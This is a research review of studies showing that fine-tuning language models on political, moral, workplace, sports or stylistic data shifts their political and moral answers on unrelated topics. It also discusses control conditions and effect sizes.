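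The count of significant changes is probably too high for both kinds of data. The settings for generating text hardly affected the scores, so the 80 tests of each model are closer to ten tests repeated eight times than to 80 independent results. The team also trained most versions only once. They trained three copies on the scientific papers, each with a different random seed, but the comparison they report is of summary quality, so it doesn't show that the political scores were stable. Some of the apparent effects of training on maths or science may be variation between training runs.

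The wording of the prompt adds further uncertainty. *A Detailed Factor Analysis* found that the phrasing of the instruction changed economic scores in all four models. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) reports similar problems in 156,000 answers that six models gave to the same test under 420 prompt variations. Demographic details in the prompt changed the results, as did asking for a free answer instead of a choice from fixed options. Models also repeated similar justifications for different positions.

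### The control that moral training needs

Suppose a model scores −4 on the economic axis before training on utilitarian verdicts and −1.5 afterward, a shift of 2.5 points to the right. If another copy is trained on the same dilemmas with neutral summaries of the facts instead of verdicts, and it scores −2, then the utilitarian verdicts account for only half a point of the shift.

One neutral copy would not be enough, because the result could depend on which neutral dataset the researchers chose. Llama's economic score moved by 0.45 points after fine-tuning on film reviews and by 3.20 after fine-tuning on maths. The neutral answers should match the moral ones in form. Researchers should also train several utilitarian and several neutral copies with different seeds, then check whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the differences within each group.

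A copy trained on deontological verdicts would help separate the effect of the theory from the effect of the examples. Yuan and colleagues used different dilemmas for the two theories, with torture and lifeboats in one prompt and refugees and hostages in the other. In training, both copies could see the same dilemmas and learn opposite verdicts. An and Du's utilitarian and deontological models come close to this, because they trained on the same 119 dilemmas. An easy first step would be to give both models the political propositions, in several wordings and with half of the statements reversed. Without neutral copies for comparison, though, this could show only that the two models differ, not whose answers had shifted.

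## How strong is this evidence beside the evidence on political opinions?

In research on political opinions, several teams have trained some copies of a model on left-wing answers and others on right-wing answers to the same questions, then asked the copies about subjects the training did not cover. Research on moral training lacks this kind of experiment.

### From guns to the economy

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) reported an early version of the finding in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six topics, including guns and crime, the economy, immigration and race. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on up to 1,000 answers from a single topic, after removing questions that touched on the other five.

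Scores ran from −1 (every answer left-leaning) to +1 (every answer right-leaning). GPT-3.5's score on the economy rose from −0.78 to +0.80 after training on right-leaning answers about guns and crime. Training Llama-2 on 100 answers about gender was enough to shift its answers about the economy and race, and 1,000 such answers still had an effect when they were mixed with about 50 times as many ordinary instructions.

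These swings are so large partly because the test prompt told the model to give a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology" and to state its position clearly. A model that has to take sides can go from mostly left-wing answers to mostly right-wing ones after a modest change in its leanings.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, used the same data on four newer Llama and Qwen models and looked inside the models for the cause of the spillover. For each topic, they compared the activations of neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers, in a left-trained and a right-trained copy. About 4 per cent of the neurons they examined had strongly different activations in the two copies on all six topics. When they copied these neurons' activations from a right-trained model into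 the original, its answers moved right on every topic.

Freezing these neurons during training reduced the spillover, while freezing randomly chosen ones did not. Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of about 20 per cent, but in their figures for Llama-3.1-8B the average error on other topics fell by a third, from 0.63 to 0.42. Different political topics therefore seem to share some neurons, but most of the spillover remained. Researchers could look for similar neurons for moral topics by comparing utilitarian and deontological copies of a model trained on medical, wartime and business dilemmas.

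### Two hundred answers about economics

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) is the strongest study so far. (This is a different Graham from the one who studied the moral foundations of liberals and conservatives.) Its training data look much less political. Claude Opus 4 wrote left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers to 200 technical economics questions, in dry academic prose. Its instructions ruled out parties, politicians, culture-war topics and moralistic language about fairness or freedom. On the question of what determines the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption at low rates, the left-leaning one favours taxing capital and wealth, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against equity.

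The team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and asked the copies about ten other subjects, including criminal justice, medicine, history before 1900 and cultural taste. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Left-leaning training moved the average score by +0.168 and right-leaning training moved it by −0.186. The paper also reports an average over the ten subjects, which moved by 0.20 in each direction. The two copies therefore ended up 0.35 to 0.40 apart, depending on the average used, although they had trained on the same 200 questions.

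Both copies shifted in the expected direction on all ten subjects and on everyday matters such as food and shopping. Their accuracy on a standard set of maths problems stayed within one percentage point of the original's, so general damage to the model is unlikely to have caused these shifts.

The result does not depend on one judge model. Graham and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score the same answers, and the pattern of shifts correlated with the original pattern at 0.98 or more. The estimated size of the shifts varied by judge, from +0.15 to +0.24 for left-leaning training and from −0.14 to −0.21 for right-leaning training.

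The team also used 159 questions that each had one left-wing and one right-wing option, so scoring the answers needed no judge. The original model chose the left-wing option 70 per cent of the time, the left-trained copy 86 per cent and the right-trained copy 42 per cent. These figures average over both orders of the options, which mattered because reversing the order changed the right-trained copy's usual choice on 40 per cent of the questions.

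The team trained only one copy of GPT-4.1 on each dataset, which weakens the evidence. But the direction of the effect was the same for several other datasets, including 62 practical questions about business and finance, 100 short exchanges about musical taste, and questions and answers that think tanks had published on their websites.

### What the balanced answers reveal

The copy trained on balanced answers moved right by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues infer that even balanced economics has right-wing implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual views. A simpler explanation is that the copy learned to present both sides. The original model averaged about 0.58, so a fall of 0.05 brought the copy closer to the neutral score of 0.5. On everyday questions, where the original was already close to 0.5, balanced training changed almost nothing.

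The shifts are different when measured against the balanced copy. Right-leaning answers moved the model only 0.15 further right than balanced answers, while left-leaning answers moved it 0.25 further left.

The Political Compass Test results show especially clearly why the balanced-training baseline is needed. GPT-4.1 scored −8.38 on the economic axis before training, −4.00 after right-leaning training and −3.50 after balanced training. A researcher who compared the right-leaning model only with the original would have attributed to right-wing economics a shift that balanced economics also produced.

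Balanced training also made the model more willing to express extreme views. On 85 prompts about topics such as race science and antisemitism, the average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 after either right-leaning or balanced training. In a rerun with more answers per prompt, the score was 0.14 for the original model, 0.29 after balanced training and 0.40 after right-leaning training. So part of the increase probably comes from fine-tuning in general, which can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless.

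Graham and colleagues also included 46 neutral questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Scores on these questions moved by −0.02 after right-leaning training and +0.05 after left-leaning training. The +0.05 shift is small, but it is a quarter of the left-trained copy's average shift on the ten subjects, so part of that average may reflect a change in tone that the judge scores as left-wing.

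### Moral questions after economics training

One of the ten subjects was moral reasoning, which the appendices label "Moral Foundations". Scores on these questions rose by 0.16 after left-leaning training, and fell by 0.15 after right-leaning training and by 0.03 after balanced training. Since the economics answers avoided moralistic language, this is spillover from politics to morality.

The scale still measures politics. A score of 0.7 means that the judge found an answer to a moral question fairly left-wing. It doesn't show whether the model would let the surgeon in Transplant kill the patient, because a utilitarian and a Kantian could both give left-wing answers.

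The two-option questions are weaker evidence that the right-wing content had an effect. On the 20 moral questions, the original model chose the left-wing option 72 per cent of the time and the right-trained copy 35 per cent. The balanced copy chose it 47 per cent of the time, so about two-thirds of the drop also occurred without right-leaning answers. The left-trained copy chose it 88 per cent of the time, which is better evidence that the political content mattered.

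The experiment also runs in the opposite direction from moral training, and a link between two opinions can be stronger in one direction than the other. Someone's view of taxation may be a strong clue to their general politics, and so to their view of authority, while their verdict on a surgeon is a weak clue to their view of taxation.

### Fairness at work

A set of 50 workplace answers, written as advice from a human-resources consultant, comes closer to teaching a moral stance. In one, a manager wants everyone back in the office five days a week, and the consultant urges caution because such rules are hardest on carers and disabled employees. In another, exit interviews show women leaving at higher rates, and the consultant calls this an urgent systemic problem and recommends a pay audit. After training on this set, GPT-4.1's answers on other subjects moved left by 0.152, about 90 per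 cent of the shift after training on left-leaning economics.

"Political stance" seems a better description of what this training teaches than "moral stance". The answers take sides on matters that divide American voters, such as pronouns and the causes of unequal outcomes between groups. There is a case for calling the training moral, because the answers also repeatedly consider who bears the burden of a decision and whether the company treats people equally, which are questions of fairness and care. But someone could care just as much about fairness and think it requires identical rules for everyone, even when average outcomes differ between groups. The data teach one contested view of fairness, which in the United States is mainly associated with the left.

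The scoring makes the result harder to interpret. The judge's instructions list an emphasis on systemic explanations as a sign of a left-wing answer, and the workplace answers trained the model to explain individual complaints in systemic terms. A model that carried over only this habit would still score further left.

A test on a smaller model, Gemma-3 12B, partly addresses this worry because no judge scored the answers. Given two options, the workplace copy chose the left-wing one 46 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the original. Training on left-leaning economics produced an increase of about the same size.

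Graham and colleagues did not train a second copy of the model to give opposing answers to the same workplace questions. A cleaner test of a moral stance would use cases without an obvious partisan side, such as a manager who gives friends the best shifts. One copy could be trained on answers that put equal treatment first, and another on answers that put loyalty first.

### What a few examples in the prompt can predict

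Graham and colleagues also tested whether prompting has the same effect as training. They put five of the economics answers into GPT-4.1's prompt and told it to continue with the same perspective and values on all topics. The fine-tuned copies received no such instruction. These are the average shifts, which differ slightly from the earlier figures because they come from separate rounds of testing:

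| Method | New economics questions | Ten other subjects | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning examples in the prompt | −0.21 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Right-leaning fine-tuning | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Left-leaning examples in the prompt | +0.17 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Left-leaning fine-tuning | +0.24 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

The team concludes that examples in the prompt show the direction of the spillover and that fine-tuning pushes the model further. This fits the left-leaning results, where prompting produced about three-quarters of the shift on other subjects and all of it on moral questions. The right-leaning results fit poorly because right-leaning prompts changed the economics answers but had almost no average effect elsewhere. They also moved criminal justice answers left by 0.11, while fine-tuning moved them right by 0.31.

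The comparison is also uneven, since the fine-tuned copies were trained on 200 answers four times each and the prompt contained only five. Even so, it is a reason to be cautious about evidence from moral conditioning, which is most of the evidence on whether moral views affect a model's politics. If a moral prompt doesn't change a model's political answers, fine-tuning on the same view might still change them, especially when the view goes against the model's existing leanings.

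### Weaker effects in a smaller model and in mixed data

In Gemma-3 12B, training on left-leaning economics moved the average by +0.09, and training on right-leaning economics moved it by −0.04. Balanced economics moved it further right, by −0.06, so the open-ended answers show no specific effect of right-wing content in this model. The 0.13 gap between the left-trained and right-trained copies is still evidence that content matters, but it is only about a third of the gap in GPT-4.1.

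The two-option questions gave a clearer result. Gemma chose the left-wing option 39 per cent of the time before training, 46 per cent after left-leaning training, 32 per cent after balanced training and 21 per cent after right-leaning training. The paper doesn't report correcting these figures for the order of the options, and with GPT-4.1 a fixed order usually made rightward shifts look larger than they were.

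Model size may explain part of the difference. Among the four models Chen and colleagues compared, the larger ones generally shifted more. The amount of training matters too, since Gemma's shifts grew when the team trained it for longer or gave LoRA more capacity. The main experiments on moral frameworks used models with four to seven billion weights, which could easily shift less than GPT-4.1 did.

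Developers often mix specialised data with general instructions. When Graham and colleagues added 200 everyday requests and coding questions to the 200 economics answers, the left-trained GPT-4.1 kept about half of its shift (+0.10 remained) and still differed significantly from the original model on all ten subjects. The right-trained copy's average shift fell to −0.02, and it still differed significantly only on the environment and science. On moral questions, the remaining shifts were +0.06 for the left-trained copy and −0.01 for the right-trained one.

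The team suggests that the effect of right-leaning training fades more because it works against GPT-4.1's initial left lean. If moral training behaves the same way, general data would weaken the effect of training for authority more than that of training for care, since models already judge violations of care harshly.

### Sports teams and Donald Trump's style

Fine-tuning on a small dataset does not always shift a model's political opinions in a recognisable direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. Each dataset had about 100 examples, and every answer was only a team name. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

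Both copies changed, but in similar ways. On nine questions with answers from 0 to 9, both became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the original almost always rated it at 9. When Terry asked for explanations, the copies sometimes defended their ratings but often contradicted themselves, said they had meant another number or wrote nonsense, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection" to explain a rating on abortion.

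Terry suggests that training may have taught the copies to express opinions, which the original usually denies having, or made them less coherent. Either would explain why opposite teams led to similar politics. This is a strong argument for using opposed training sets, because if Terry had trained only the Southern copy and asked only about guns, the result would have looked like conservative spillover.

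The GPT-4.1 study used about as many exchanges about music, and these did produce opposite shifts. They gave many more clues to the speaker's character than the name of a favorite college football team would. In one answer, the speaker prefers country music because hip-hop doesn't feel as real. In another, the speaker recommends songs for children that don't have "filthy" lyrics.

Training on a writing style can also change a model's political answers, even when the text has little political content. In another experiment, a researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini rated almost all of the rewritten excerpts as politically neutral, and rated more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After training on them, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the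 Political Compass Test. The effect was smaller but still present when half of the training text was in Wallace's original wording.

The persona route explains this well, because few writing styles are so clearly associated with one politician. Alternatively, a model imitating Trump might leave subtle traces of the whole character in its word choices, which a closely related model could pick up. Both models came from OpenAI, so repeating the experiment with text written by another company's model would help to test this. Graham and colleagues took that precaution by having Claude write the economics answers for GPT-4.1.

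Their results suggest that style matters in less extreme cases too. Rewriting the economics answers in the friendly tone of an ordinary assistant, with the same arguments, reduced the average shifts from 0.20 in each direction to +0.16 and −0.13. A utilitarian answer full of numbers and a deontological answer full of stern prohibitions could therefore shift a model's politics differently because of their style.

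### From political training to moral training

The political experiments make it more plausible that moral training can change political answers. Fine-tuning on 50 to 200 harmless-looking answers can shift a large model's responses on subjects those answers never mention, including moral questions. But these results give little basis for predicting which way training on a moral theory would shift political answers.

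"Left" and "right" name sets of opinions that people often express together. Utilitarianism is not as consistently associated with a set of political opinions, and prompts that only named the theory did not move models in a consistent direction. A stance such as respect for authority has much clearer political associations, so the political results are a better guide to the effects of training on it, particularly if the training answers argue for the stance in general terms. They are a poor guide to the effects of training on bare verdicts about cases like Transplant, because those verdicts carry less political information.

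Each economics answer in the training data is a paragraph of reasons from one consistent point of view. The refusals that Del Pinal and colleagues taught under four constitutions also have this form, so their models would be a good place to look for political spillover. The effect would probably be small, though. Training on openly opposed economic views produced a gap of only 0.13 in Gemma, so a gap between consequentialist and deontological copies of a smaller model could easily be under 0.05.

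The table compares the main evidence on each side:

| | Moral training | Political training |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-4B (An and Du), Mistral-7B (Del Pinal and colleagues), Llama-2 7B (Choi and colleagues) | Ten in all, from GPT-2-XL and Llama-2-7B (Chen and colleagues) to GPT-4.1 (Graham and colleagues) |
| Opposed training sets | Different theories applied to the same dilemmas or the same harmful requests | Left-leaning and right-leaning answers to the same questions |
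| Controls | Unrelated training data in Choi and colleagues' study; no neutral answers to the same dilemmas or requests | Balanced answers, neutral test questions, several judges and questions that need no judge |
| Distance tested | New dilemmas, unfamiliar harmful requests, general ethical statements and toxic text; no political questions after training on a single framework | Other political topics, moral questions and everyday preferences |
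| Effect size | After harassment-only training, 84 per cent agreement with utilitarian statements for the consequentialist copy and 35 per cent for the deontological one | +0.168 and −0.186 on a scale from 0 to 1 in GPT-4.1; +0.09 and −0.04 in Gemma-3 12B |
| Replication | No independent repeat found | Three teams found spillover between topics, two of them with the same dataset; Terry found changes without a clear direction |
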